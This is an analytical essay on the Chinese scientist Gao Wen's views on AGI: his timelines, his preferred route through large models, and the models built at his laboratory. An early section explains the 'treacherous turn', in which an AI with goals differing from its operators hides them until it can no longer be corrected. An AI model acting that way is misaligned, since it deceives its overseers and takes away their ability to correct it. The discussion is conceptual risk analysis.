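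The brain-inspired hardware, the use of trusted computing and the emphasis on consciousness owe less to him. The paper was also not the first in China on the subject. Wang Yanyu (王彦雨, 2020) had already discussed in *人工智能风险研究* how strong AI might become a major danger, and argued that ethical codes and corporate self-regulation would largely fail to contain it.

### Does the danger depend on consciousness?

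The 2021 paper treats consciousness as part of the definition of AGI, a source of danger and a condition for disobedience. It also expresses the hope that meta-learning will help AGI develop human-like consciousness, but never explains why researchers should try to produce a property it describes as uncontrollable.

They may be using the word "consciousness" for several things. The Logogram essay suggests that in the passage on meta-learning, the word means something like the mental structure that lets people learn from few examples. Elsewhere it seems to cover a system's awareness of its own situation and its ability to scheme. The argument makes more sense on this reading, but it then has little to do with consciousness in the ordinary sense of having experiences.

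A treacherous turn requires a system whose goals differ from those of its operators, which can predict that they will correct it if they find out, and which can behave differently once they no longer have the power to do so. The system doesn't need to have experiences. A chess program sets traps without feeling anything, and a more general planner could do the same to its operators. The paper's discussion of behaviour relies only on the machine's analytical ability and knowledge.

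Recent work on AI safety mostly treats the danger as independent of consciousness. Shah and colleagues sort the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment, where a system acts against its developers' intentions, is closest to the danger the 2021 paper describes, and it involves no judgement about whether the system is conscious. Fang Binxing made the same point in his November 2026 lecture when he said that an AI agent needn't be conscious to treat human intervention as an obstacle. Even Zhang Bo, who has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary, according to the Logogram essay.

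If planning and concealment are enough to make AI dangerous, governments can test for both now. They could wait for signs of consciousness if the danger depended on it, but they would have no reliable way of recognising them. Doubts about machine consciousness are no reason to expect machines to be safe, which is relevant to Gao's later remarks on strong AI.

### Can a passive AGI learn to learn?

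The 2021 paper says in its conclusion that, to protect privacy, AGI should serve people only passively and shouldn't learn on its own initiative. A system that collects whatever it can find would learn a great deal about people who never agreed to it. But this fits badly with the hopes the paper expresses for meta-learning, and with its statement that designing an AGI capable of "self-development" depends on good rules for the AGI's evolution.

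The two can be reconciled up to a point, because a system may be very good at learning and still learn only when its operators give it a task and the data for it. If this is what the authors mean by "passively", they want operators to control when an AGI learns and from what, which is reasonable.

Keeping the system passive doesn't work for the intelligence explosion. A system that repeatedly improves itself has to find out what to improve and how, and it has to do so faster than people can supervise, or there would be no explosion. People could control the starting conditions, as the paper proposes, but the system wouldn't be passive afterwards. They would have to either give up passivity or slow self-improvement to a pace at which they approve each step. The paper doesn't discuss this choice.

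AI developers have since moved away from passive AI. Companies now sell agents that search for information, write and run programs, and keep working for hours without instructions. The 2021 proposal would rule out many of these agents if applied strictly to current AI, although the authors meant it for AGI.

### Whose paper is it?

Huang Tiejun is the sixth author and Gao the seventh, positions computer scientists usually give to senior professors. The only affiliation in the English version is Peking University's computer science department, and Pengcheng Laboratory isn't mentioned.

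The references suggest that the paper's argument came mainly from Huang. Four of the 23 are to his work, including the review behind the 20-year estimate, his side of the 2018 dispute over AGI and a 2015 newspaper article on whether humans can build a "super brain", while none are to Gao's. Gao may still have commented on drafts or suggested the topic, but the paper contains no argument traceable to him.

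A Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project funded the paper. The project's title refers to a strategy for AI that is secure and "independent and controllable" (自主可控). Zhu Shiqiang (朱世强) and Wang Yongheng (王永恒) (2021), in *基于人工智能的内容安全发展战略研究*, date its launch to March 2019, about five months after the Politburo session. Gao's role in the project beyond that of co-author is unclear, because neither Zhu and Wang nor the AGI paper names a project leader. He would have been an obvious choice, since he was a member of the academy and had just lectured on the subject.

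At least five other papers from the project appeared in the same issue, and they show that little of the project was about AGI. Zhu and Wang write about "content security", which includes making sure that online material meets political, legal and moral requirements. They recommend using AI to detect banned content and building a large simulator for contests over public opinion. Gao Lei (高蕾), Fu Yongquan (符永铨) and colleagues (2021), in *我国人工智能核心软硬件发展战略研究*, set goals for China's AI chips and basic software up to 2035. Shi Wen (施文), Wang Kaiwen (王楷文) and colleagues (2021), in *多无人系统协同中的人工智能安全探索*, write about groups of unmanned vehicles, which they consider important for defence. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense*, write about protecting networks. The word *anquan* covers all these subjects, so an academy project on AI *anquan* is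 not evidence that the academy was especially worried about losing control of AGI.

Gao is also listed last on the project's ethics paper. Liu Lu (刘露), Yang Xiaolei (杨晓雷) and Gao (2021), in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, discuss privacy, biased algorithms, forged videos, unemployment and liability for driverless car crashes. They don't mention strong AI or superintelligence. They want regulation to expand in stages as the technology develops, with room for public debate, and they warn that overly strict laws could discourage small companies. For new products they suggest "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test them under lighter rules as long as the risks stay under control.

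The two papers came out on the same day, and both mention aircraft whose pilots couldn't take back control from the autopilot. Otherwise, they present quite different ideas of what is dangerous about AI. Gao is listed in the same position among the authors on both, so the order doesn't show which concerns he felt more strongly. Most likely, he was supporting colleagues in different fields who were working on one large project.

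Huang, by contrast, has spoken about AGI for years. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute founded in 2018. According to the Logogram essay, he already saw no fundamental obstacle in 2015 to a machine that could surpass the human brain. He has consistently predicted AGI by around 2045. In 2024 he said that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything a human can, orders of magnitude faster. He had also worked on governance before the AGI paper, co-writing a review of China's ethical principles for AI and the technology for putting them into practice (Wu Wenjun 吴文峻, Huang and Gong Ke 龚克, 2020, *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*).

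In 2023 Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two years later he said that people should speed up work on defences rather than slow down AI. He has also called for putting as much effort into the risks as into development, though he doubts that it will happen. According to the Logogram essay, his own institute hasn't produced much safety research.

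The AGI paper's demand that AGI should only serve people passively is hard to reconcile with his other statements. In 2015 he hoped that humanity would transcend its physical limits and merge into the evolution of the superbrain, and he has since spoken of AI expanding into space while humans watch over the earth. The demand may have come from one of the other authors, possibly Gao, or the group may have settled on it because it was easy for everyone to accept.

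The paper alone can't support the ChinaTalk contributor's description of Gao as vocal about the risks of AI. It does show that in 2021 he took the loss of control over AGI seriously enough to co-author a paper on it in his own academy's journal, with a colleague who expected AGI within about 25 years. Gao didn't endorse that estimate, since the authors presented the four opinions about AGI without choosing among them.

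## Does Gao think AGI is near, distant or undefined?

Gao appears to think that AGI is coming, but he doesn't say when. His clearest statement is in a long article he signed in 2023, where he wrote that AI had not yet reached true AGI and that the world was on the "eve" of it. In his 2025 *People's Daily* essay, he wrote that the world was in transition from weak AI to strong AI, without defining either term. The essay alone could support almost any forecast, but the 2023 article rules some out.

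### The essay in *People's Daily*

The newspaper printed Gao's essay, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, on page 9 on 24 February 2025, in a column for studying and implementing Xi Jinping Thought, the general secretary's official doctrine. As its subtitle indicates, the essay aims to help readers "deeply comprehend" Xi's statements on AI. A scientist who writes for this column can add expertise, but his job is to explain Xi's ideas, so a personal forecast of AGI would be out of place.

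Party organisations use essays like this as study material. The Beijing Institute of Technology's political study guide for staff and students for May 2025 (北京理工大学, *5月份全校师生理论学习指南*) lists Gao's essay first among its three optional readings. Eleven of the twelve compulsory items are Xi's speeches, articles, meetings and tours, including the Politburo's April session on AI.

The essay came out five weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. Gao mentions DeepSeek three times and attributes its worldwide success to low training costs and openness. His remarks on strong AI could therefore be read as a reaction to DeepSeek.

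Those remarks fill one short paragraph at the end of the essay's second part. Gao writes that AI worldwide is in transition from weak to strong AI and has become an important support for countries' strategic competitiveness. He predicts that "AI plus high-speed mobile internet" will be the basic setting of social life. Further ahead, he expects strong AI to disrupt everything and to strengthen "new quality productive forces", the party's term for growth based on advanced technology. He adds that whoever achieves a breakthrough first will lead future development.

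### What he has written, and when

The abstract of the 2021 paper on the risks of AGI ends with a call to prepare for the "unknown coming era of AGI". Gao had six co-authors on that paper, while the later statements in the table appeared under his name alone.

| Date | Chinese term | Gist in English | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 强人工智能 (AGI) | Its era is coming but unknown. | Co-authored paper |
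| Second half of 2023 | 通用性的人工智能 (GAI) | Large models have achieved it. | Signed article |
| Second half of 2023 | 人工通用智能 (AGI) | AI has not truly reached it yet. | Same article |
| Second half of 2023 | "AGI" (准强人工智能, quasi-strong AI) | The world is on its eve, in a state of uncertainty. | Same article |
| Second half of 2023 | 强人工智能 | The world is in transition to it. Its disruptive effects lie further ahead. | Same article |
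| 24 February 2025 | 通用人工智能 | Large models have raised the curtain on it. | *People's Daily* essay |
| 24 February 2025 | 强人工智能 | The world is in transition to it. Its disruptive effects lie further ahead. | Same essay |

The table omits some of Gao's public remarks. He also spoke about AI in November 2023 and March 2025, and Sun and Zheng reported his four proposals for Chinese research in September 2026. He may have named a year for AGI on one of these occasions or another. He named no year in the listed texts, where he had the most time to choose his words.

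### The same sentences in 2023

The 2023 article is about frontier AI and "high-quality development", the party's phrase for growth that doesn't rely on sheer volume. It dates from the second half of the year, since Gao discusses rules on generative AI that the government issued in July. Its sentence about the transition from weak to strong AI and its prediction about mobile internet are identical to those in the 2025 essay. The sentence on strong AI's effects is nearly the same. For 2025, Gao or an editor added the reference to new quality productive forces and cut a warning that China would be at a disadvantage in global competition if it fell behind.

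The claim about a transition is more than a year older than R1, so DeepSeek's success can't have prompted it. In between, developers introduced models that work through a problem at length before answering, and models became much better at mathematics and programming. If Gao had meant the sentence as a report on how far AI had come, he would probably have revised it. He seems to have used it more to describe the whole period, which began with the first large models in 2018.

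The 2025 essay omits the 2023 article's definition of AGI, its statement that AI has not reached AGI, and its remark about the eve of AGI. It also leaves out the proposal that China study the dangers of AGI and adjust its strategy accordingly. The abbreviation "AGI" doesn't appear in the essay at all.

Gao may have become less sure of these views, but there are simpler explanations. A newspaper essay is much shorter, and this one had to be about Xi's ideas. Gao isn't a government spokesman, but he was writing in the party's newspaper, and caution is normal in official settings. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a newsletter article by a participant in many discussions between Chinese, American and European experts, describes China's official statements on AGI as more cautious than the intense American debate.

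### How much of the wording is his own?

Much of the essay's language about competition comes from the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Gao repeats the plan's description of AI as the "new focus of international competition". The plan opens with the aim of seizing a major strategic opportunity and building a first-mover advantage for China, and Gao's title similarly refers to seizing a historic opportunity. The plan also says developed countries are trying to hold the leading role (主导权) in technological competition. Gao uses the same word for what a country or company would gain by achieving a breakthrough first.

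The sentence about strong AI also follows a conventional pattern, "whoever does this will have that", which Gao uses three times in the essay. He quotes Xi as saying that whoever grasps the opportunities of big data and AI has the pulse of the times, and he writes that whoever takes the lead in AI will have more say on the international stage. Because the sentence about strong AI fits this pattern so well, it is weak evidence that Gao has a considered theory of how AGI would affect the balance of power.

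Gao helped draft the plan, so some of these phrases may have been his originally, but officials and scientists have repeated them since.

The claim that AI is moving from weak to strong looks less official. It appears in a part of the essay that doesn't quote Xi, and it isn't in the lines Gao quotes from him elsewhere. Xinhua's report of the 2018 Politburo session mentions neither strong AI nor AGI. Gao made the claim at least twice in texts he signed, so he evidently stands by it.

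Gao's co-author Huang Tiejun, or Huang's colleagues, may still have supplied material for the 2023 article, possibly including the passages on AGI. The article discusses at length the models and datasets of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs. It also praises a high-speed camera from Peking University that records light as spikes, which is Huang's field. Their involvement is a guess based on the choice of examples, but it is a reason not to assume that Gao came up with every phrase.

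### What does he mean by strong AI?

Early in the 2023 article, Gao divides AI into general (通用) and specialised (专用), and notes that people also call these strong and weak. He then says that people understand general AI in two ways:

- The media and the public usually mean general-purpose AI, which can handle many tasks. He calls it 通用性的人工智能 and gives it the English abbreviation GAI.
- Specialists mean AI that reaches human level in every respect, adapts to challenges from its surroundings and can do every task a person can. He calls it 人工通用智能 and abbreviates it as AGI.

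In the specialists' term, the word for "general" (*tongyong*) comes directly before "intelligence". Gao evidently shares Hannas and colleagues' concern about word order, at least when he has space to be precise.

Gao's account of who uses which meaning helps interpret his 2025 newspaper essay, which says that large models have raised the curtain on 通用人工智能. If newspaper readers generally take the term to mean general-purpose AI, he probably expected them to understand it that way. His statement is then a modest claim about general-purpose AI, not a forecast of AGI.

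The term "strong AI" is harder to interpret because Gao presents it as another name for general AI, so it could have either meaning. But in the paragraph about the transition, he must mean more than general-purpose AI. He wonders there who will be first to reach strong AI, and he had already written in 2023 that large models had achieved general-purpose AI. He also wrote that ChatGPT had set the public dreaming about the future of strong AI, which implies that ChatGPT itself fell short of it.

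That leaves AI that can do everything a person can, or something beyond it. Gao applies the phrase "quasi-strong AI" to AGI in the 2023 article, which suggests the second. If AGI is only nearly strong, full strong AI must need some further property. That property might be consciousness, which the 2021 paper includes in its definition of AGI. However, Gao doesn't mention consciousness in either of his later texts, and his 2023 definition of AGI is entirely about what a system can do. He may have used "quasi-strong" to avoid the question of machine minds.

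His claim that the transition has begun is much stronger on some of these meanings than on others.

| If strong AI means | then the transition is | and its arrival is |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | largely over | in the past |
| AI that can do every human task | under way since large models appeared | ahead, perhaps soon |
| AGI with consciousness | impossible to confirm | impossible to date |

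The middle row fits Gao's texts best, because he treats large models as a real step towards strong AI but human-level ability as still missing. That row sets a demanding standard. A system that writes excellent software but can't repair a pipe in an unfamiliar house would fail it, so Gao could consistently deny that AGI has arrived long after machines do most office work better than people.

### Near, distant or undefined

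Several of Gao's phrases suggest that he thinks AGI is near. He describes a transition that has started, which should end at some point, and in 2023 he added that the path to general intelligence was becoming clearer. His word "eve" (前夜) suggests it most strongly, since it places AGI just ahead. Gao sounds as though he expects AGI much sooner than Tan Tieniu, who told the legislature in 2018 that general AI was still in its starting phase.

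But none of these words specifies a length of time. Writers use "eve" for revolutions that are months or decades away, and Gao said immediately afterwards that the world was in a state of uncertainty. A transition can also be slow. In the 2023 article he traces AI back to 1956, so weak AI had lasted more than sixty years when large models appeared. A twenty-year transition would be short by comparison, but hardly anyone would call AGI near if it were twenty years away.

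The case that Gao thinks AGI is distant rests on the phrase 着眼更长远的未来, "looking to the longer-term future", with which he introduces the effects of strong AI. He contrasts this with the future in which AI and fast mobile networks shape daily life, so he expects the disruption from strong AI to come later. But he dates neither period. He is also writing about when strong AI will transform economies and the balance between countries. That might happen years after someone builds it, because offices and factories need time to reorganise around a new technology and a new system can be expensive at first.

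Gao's recommendations are somewhat better evidence that he thinks AGI is distant. His 2025 essay ends with six tasks for China, which include developing key technologies, linking up the country's computing centres and supporting open-source AI. He doesn't mention strong AI or AGI in any of them. If he expected human-level AI within two or three years, he would probably have given some advice on how to respond, at least for workers or schools. In 2023 he did recommend research on general AI and on the dangers of AGI, so he hadn't always considered it too remote for policy. The format of the 2025 essay could alone explain why he left such recommendations out.

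Gao leaves the distance to AGI undefined in his 2025 essay. He gives no date, threshold or test for strong AI, so nothing that happens in the next ten years could prove him wrong. He could say that the transition had ended if someone announced AGI tomorrow, or that it was still going on if nobody had built it by 2040.

"Undefined" goes too far as a description of Gao's views as a whole, because the 2023 definition of AGI sets a threshold of human level at every task. He applied that threshold when he wrote that existing models fell short, but he did not explain how to measure human level, how many tasks to check or whether physical work counts. He also gave no date, and in these texts he never adopted Huang's loose estimate of 2045.

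Gao probably regards human-level AI as a real prospect that large models have brought closer, and either doesn't know or doesn't want to say how close. I would put little weight on anything more exact. The 2025 essay gives no date, so people who quote it as a sign that a senior Chinese adviser expects AGI soon, or quote its "longer-term future" as a sign of scepticism, are adding one themselves.

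### Does whoever gets there first lead?

The claim about first movers is conditional, so Gao could believe it whether he expected strong AI in 2027 or 2077. It matters because it resembles an argument common in the United States, that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage over all others, so governments should race for it.

English translations can exaggerate the resemblance. Chinese nouns have no plural, so 实现突破 can mean "achieve the breakthrough", which suggests a single finishing line, or "make breakthroughs", which describes ordinary success in research. Official usage favours the plural. According to the readout of the Politburo's April 2025 session, Xi said that gaining the lead in AI requires breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. The plural also fits Gao's view better, because the gradual transition he describes has no obvious moment at which someone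 could come first. 主导权 is also ambiguous. Translating it as "dominance" suggests control over other countries, but it can simply mean a leading role in setting a technology's direction.

Gao doesn't explain why the first to succeed would stay ahead, but there are at least two possible reasons. One is in the 2021 paper, which describes an AI that improves itself faster and faster. If a country had such a system even a few months before its rivals, they might be unable to catch up. The other reason, closer to Gao's career, is that a technical standard or software platform with many users is hard to displace, and its owners can shape what others build. This would give the leader influence over an industry, but rivals could still catch up or develop an alternative, as Gao and his colleagues did with AVS in video coding.

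The history of large models up to 2025 doesn't support the claim very well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took a clear lead. By May 2023, according to figures in Gao's article, Chinese developers had released 79 large models, though he acknowledged that the best foreign language models were still ahead. Less than two years later, DeepSeek had nearly caught up with them. OpenAI's early lead brought it users and investment but didn't stop others from learning how to build similar systems.

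In 2023 Gao wrote that open-source models would help narrow the gap between China and the United States. In 2025 he called for more support for them and wrote that open source can break down barriers between technologies and industries. If breakthroughs spread this easily, whoever makes one first will not keep the advantage for long. Gao could argue that strong AI would be different because its owner would have more reason to keep it secret or because it would improve itself, but he makes neither argument in the essay.

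## Which route to AGI does he back, and what has his laboratory built?

Gao backs large models. In his 2025 *People's Daily* essay, he writes that they will remain the "main direction" (主要方向) of AGI development for the foreseeable future. This is the essay's most specific technical judgement, and it is probably his own, since nothing in that paragraph comes from Xi.

The sentence may be less bold than it looks in English, because 通用人工智能 could mean merely general-purpose AI here. If so, Gao predicts only that such AI will keep developing through the kind of system that already provides it. If he means human-level AI, his prediction is riskier, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether large models could reach it. Either way, "main" allows for other routes, and he doesn't say that large models will be enough by themselves.

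Gao co-signed a 2021 paper that predicted AGI would come from imitating the brain. About five weeks before the paper came out, his laboratory had published a language model with 200 billion parameters, so it was already spending money on a different route from the one he put his name to.

### The reasons in the essay

Gao's main reason in 2025 was that large models were getting cheaper and easier to use. He attributed this to sparser architectures and to Chinese developers' own parallel-training software, which splits the training of one model among many chips. He also expected models to combine text, images, sound and video, and so take on more complex tasks.

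In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or part of a word). A sparse model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

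C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same total size would have needed 18 times as many. The saving has a price, because the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and the dense model would probably perform better.

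DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That was low enough to surprise people in the industry, though it excludes earlier experiments and salaries and so understates the full cost of developing such a model. Gao had reason to care about costs, since in 2023 he estimated that a private copy of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters cost a Chinese user 20 to 30 million yuan a year, or roughly $3 to $4 million.

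In a multimodal model, encoders turn pictures and sounds into lists of numbers, which the network processes together with the numbers that represent words. This lets one model describe a photograph or answer a spoken question. This part of the route is closest to Gao's own work on video and computer vision.

These are good reasons to expect that people will use large models widely, but they don't show that the models can reach human level. Lower costs help models reach that level only if more training keeps producing new abilities, which the essay doesn't discuss.

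### The 2023 article on frontier techniques

Gao explains his preference more fully in the 2023 article *人工智能前沿技术和高质量发展解析* ("An analysis of frontier AI techniques and high-quality development"). A teachers' newsletter in Chengdu reprinted it that December next to a speech by Xi, without giving its original source.

The article divides the history of AI into three stages. Researchers first tried to reproduce reasoning with formal logic, then wrote down experts' knowledge as rules, and finally turned to deep learning from large amounts of data. Gao thinks the first two approaches aimed too high and had too few practical uses, which is why the field went through booms and slumps. With deep learning, the aim changed from "manufacturing" intelligence to "acquiring" it. One might expect this view from an engineer who made his career in standards and working systems. He trusts a method that produces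 something useful along the way, although that doesn't guarantee it will lead to human-level AI.

Gao says a large model has at least 10 billion parameters, can handle all kinds of problems, and shows "emergence", meaning abilities its developers didn't expect. He calls emergence the most important new feature in almost 70 years of AI.

Some of that surprise may come from how researchers measure ability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that a smooth improvement can look like a sudden jump if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. If a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, and its accuracy on each step rises from 70% to 95%, its chance of solving the problem rises from about 3% (0.7¹⁰) to about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The new ability is still real and useful, but it may be less mysterious than Gao suggests. He concedes that developers have made progress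 mostly by trial and error and that nobody understands how intelligence emerges in these models.

Gao attributes ChatGPT's success partly to its size, but also to the Transformer (a network design that lets a model relate each word to the others around it), training on many tasks, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. So by "large models" he means a growing set of techniques, which makes his route harder to refute than the simple claim that bigger networks will become intelligent.

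Gao acknowledged that most of the main algorithms for building, training, adjusting and running large models came from the United States. He also complained that Chinese text made up less than 5% of Common Crawl, a widely used collection of web pages, and thought that models trained on such collections naturally "think in English". He estimated that data accounts for more than 60% of a model's intelligence, but didn't explain how he had arrived at the figure.

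Gao expected China to catch up first in vision and multimodal models. He gave several examples from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, including Emu, which accepts and produces both text and images. But the Chinese model that attracted the most attention afterwards, R1, was a language model, and Gao had thought China was further behind in language.

He didn't want China to rely only on improving existing systems. His recommendations included research on the basic principles of large models, new architectures, and models for video and for robots.

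### Open source after DeepSeek

Gao has argued for open-source AI since at least 2023, when he listed the lack of an internationally influential open platform among China's weaknesses. DeepSeek's success gave him a prominent example. In the 2025 essay he argues that developers can adapt an open model, so companies that cannot afford to train one can still build products on it. He also expects openness to make AI more transparent and help the industry agree on standards. He wants the government to attract developers from around the world to work on open-source models.

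The argument about adaptation is strong. The one about transparency is only partly right, because DeepSeek published R1's parameters (its "weights") but not its training data. Researchers can run such a model and study its internal workings, but they can't find out exactly what it learned from, and the weights aren't easy to interpret.

Earlier in the same essay, Gao presents AI as a way to achieve "high-level technological self-reliance". Giving technology away can still serve that aim, because nobody can cut Chinese companies off from a model they have already downloaded. If foreign developers build on Chinese models, China also gains influence over the tools they use.

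### The laboratory's models

Pengcheng Laboratory was building large models well before ChatGPT. Its technical reports make it possible to compare two early models with a recent one.

| | PanGu-α | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2025 |
| Main partner | Huawei | Baidu | Tsinghua University |
| Parameters | 200 billion | 260 billion | 2 billion |
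| Training data | 1.1 terabytes of text | about 4 terabytes of text, plus a knowledge graph | 2.2 trillion tokens |
| Chips | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 | Nvidia V100 and Ascend 910 | Ascend 910A |
| Release | weights of smaller versions | no weights for the full model | weights, data and training method |
| Gao a named author? | no | yes | no |

PanGu-α was mainly an engineering achievement. Less than a year after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the Chinese team showed that it could train a slightly larger model on Huawei's chips and software. Much of the technical report explains how the team divided the work among 2,048 processors, the parallel training problem that Gao mentions in his essay. The team kept just over 1% of its roughly 80 terabytes of raw text, which fits Gao's complaint that China has plenty of data but little of good quality.

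PanGu-α's results were modest. The version with 2.6 billion parameters beat an earlier Chinese model of the same size on most of 16 language tasks. For the 200-billion version, the report mainly gives samples of its writing. That version was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, or one for every five parameters. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that training a dense model on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computing. By that rule, the 200-billion version needed about 4 trillion tokens, a hundred times what it got. Many other models of the time were also too large for the amount of training they received.

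Baidu and the laboratory trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on text and a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Even in 2021, then, the laboratory was combining raw text with knowledge that people had organised in advance. They also trained the model to tell its own writing from real text, so that it could discard less credible answers. The model set new records on 68 language datasets. Gao is second to last in the long list of authors, but as with the 2021 AGI paper, his position reveals little about his own part in the work.

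In 2023 the laboratory introduced PengCheng Mind (鹏城·脑海), a dense language model that again had 200 billion parameters and ran on Ascend chips. The laboratory has published far less about this model's training than about PanGu-α's. Gao's 2023 article lists PengCheng Mind among China's leading language models, along with those of Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba.

Kaiyuan-2B, a later member of the PengCheng Mind series, was meant to show how to train a good small model on limited hardware. Its developers published enough for others to reproduce the work. During training, they repeated the best data and gradually raised the quality of the text. The model performs about as well as other fully open models of its size. With 2 billion parameters, it falls below Gao's threshold for a large model, but it meets his ideal of openness better than PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 Titan or even DeepSeek's R1.

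None of these models is close to the frontier in late 2026, and Chinese companies now build the country's strongest models. In December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among models with downloadable weights on an index by the tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Pengcheng is better known for its machines, and Nanfang Daily (南方日报, 2026) reported in July that the Cloud Brain had won first prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award. The laboratory's early models show that Gao's institution took large models seriously before most governments had heard of them, but the companies' results are much more useful as evidence that large models lead to AGI.

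### Zhu Songchun's criticism

Zhu Songchun (朱松纯) is one of the best-known opponents of the large-model route in China. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and heads the School of Intelligence at Peking University, where Gao is also a professor. On 19 July 2026 he told a forum in Shanghai that the industry had been wasting resources because of three mistaken beliefs. Song Yajuan (宋雅娟, 2026), in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答"何以为人"*, gives them as follows:

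- People equate large language models with AGI because they confuse statistical matching with real understanding.
- They have a superstitious faith in scaling, the idea that enough computing power and data will produce intelligence.
- Companies exaggerate the threat from AI to attract investors, which Zhu calls "Oppenheimer-style marketing".

Zhu says a true AGI must go beyond its assigned tasks, set its own goals and act on an internal system of values. He says a language model can't answer why it should do something. A 2026 brochure from his institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (北京通用人工智能研究院), describes its alternative as "small data, big tasks". Under this approach, an agent should learn from few examples, as a child does, and its values, rather than a mass of data, should drive its development.

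Zhu also objects on political grounds that Chinese researchers too often improve on Western ideas instead of having their own, and so end up explaining concepts that America proposes. Gao made a similar complaint in 2023 about the lack of original Chinese algorithms, but he wants China to become stronger on the existing route and do more basic research, while Zhu wants a different theory of intelligence that draws on Chinese philosophy.

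The evidence for Zhu's alternative is thin. Song reports that the third version of Zhu's agent, Tong Tong, came first in an "authoritative" evaluation and beat GPT-5 on six tasks, but doesn't name the evaluation. The institute has its own rating standard, TongTest, and if Zhu meant that one, his team evaluated its own agent. GPT-5 was also almost a year old by then. Zhu's group has used a simulator of social life in traffic management and policy assessment, which shows that it can build useful systems, but a simulator is far from AGI.

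Many Chinese scientists share his doubts about language models. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collect a range of these doubts and point out that China also supports other routes to general AI, whereas Western companies have concentrated on language models. Supporting several routes is a reasonable way to spread the risk, and Gao does not oppose it in his essay.

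### "Bounded intelligence"

A less sweeping challenge came from an August 2026 article in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, which Gao used to lead. The article's title, *通用人工智能是发展AI的主要方向吗?*, means "Is AGI the main direction for developing AI?" Gao's essay uses the same two Chinese words for "main direction", but they are too common to show that the article is a reply to him.

The article argues that the main goal should be "trustworthy and usable AI" instead of AGI based on language models. It calls for more "bounded intelligence" and recommends developing AGI in data centres alongside specialised AI. This is compatible with Gao's view that large models are the main route to AGI, since someone could hold that view and still think that most hospitals and factories need something narrower. Most of the uses he recommends in the 2025 essay, such as assisted driving and medical support,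 would suit a bounded system well.

The two disagree more about where to put money and talent. If specialised AI is equally important, a country should hesitate before devoting most of its best chips to ever larger models. But developers can often make a specialised system by adapting a large model, in which case spending on the general model helps both tracks.

### The case for Gao's side

Other Chinese researchers have made the same argument as Gao. In an essay that Huanqiu (环球网) carried in 2025, Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and a founder of the AI company Zhipu, wrote that large models had laid the foundation for AGI. He praised open source for breaking down barriers between technologies and industries. Some of his phrases are nearly identical to those in Gao's essay, so their agreement may come more from shared official language than from independent judgement.

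The results of autumn 2026 are much stronger support. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That same month, a research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. It seems unlikely that a system could do either by matching patterns in old text, unless "matching" is defined to include most of what people call reasoning.

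Besides training these language models on more data, their developers use reinforcement learning and let them work on a problem for a long time before answering. Zhu could fairly say that scaling up text prediction would not have been enough. But Gao's 2023 account of large models already included reinforcement learning, so the results still count in favour of his route.

Zhu's demand that an AGI set its own goals is harder to settle with a test. Tang's definition of AGI similarly requires a system to create and complete its own tasks. Gao's 2023 definition doesn't, so a machine that could do every human task on request would qualify. There is a good reason to prefer Gao's definition, since he and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that they wanted AGI to serve people only passively, and they worried about a machine with its own aims.

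Current models fall well short of Gao's standard. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs, at least as well as a human professional. The best system completed 2.5% when Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Despite this large gain, the model still failed on more than half of the jobs, all of which people can do at a computer.

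The strongest of these results are also American, but Chinese supporters of the route can point to progress with domestic hardware. At a forum in Changsha on 9 November 2026, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that his company now trains and runs its models entirely on large clusters of Chinese chips, as Wang Yang (王杨), He Qing (何青) and colleagues (2026) report in *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能*. Zhang has products to sell, and the report includes no measure of the models' quality. If he is right, a private company now does routinely what Pengcheng and Huawei set out to prove possible with PanGu-α. Zhang also listed what he thinks large models still need to reach AGI, including the ability to handle long tasks and to train themselves. He wants developers to write ethics and law into the model's "value function", so he is closer to Zhu than one would expect from the argument over routes.

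## Why does he treat computing power as national infrastructure?

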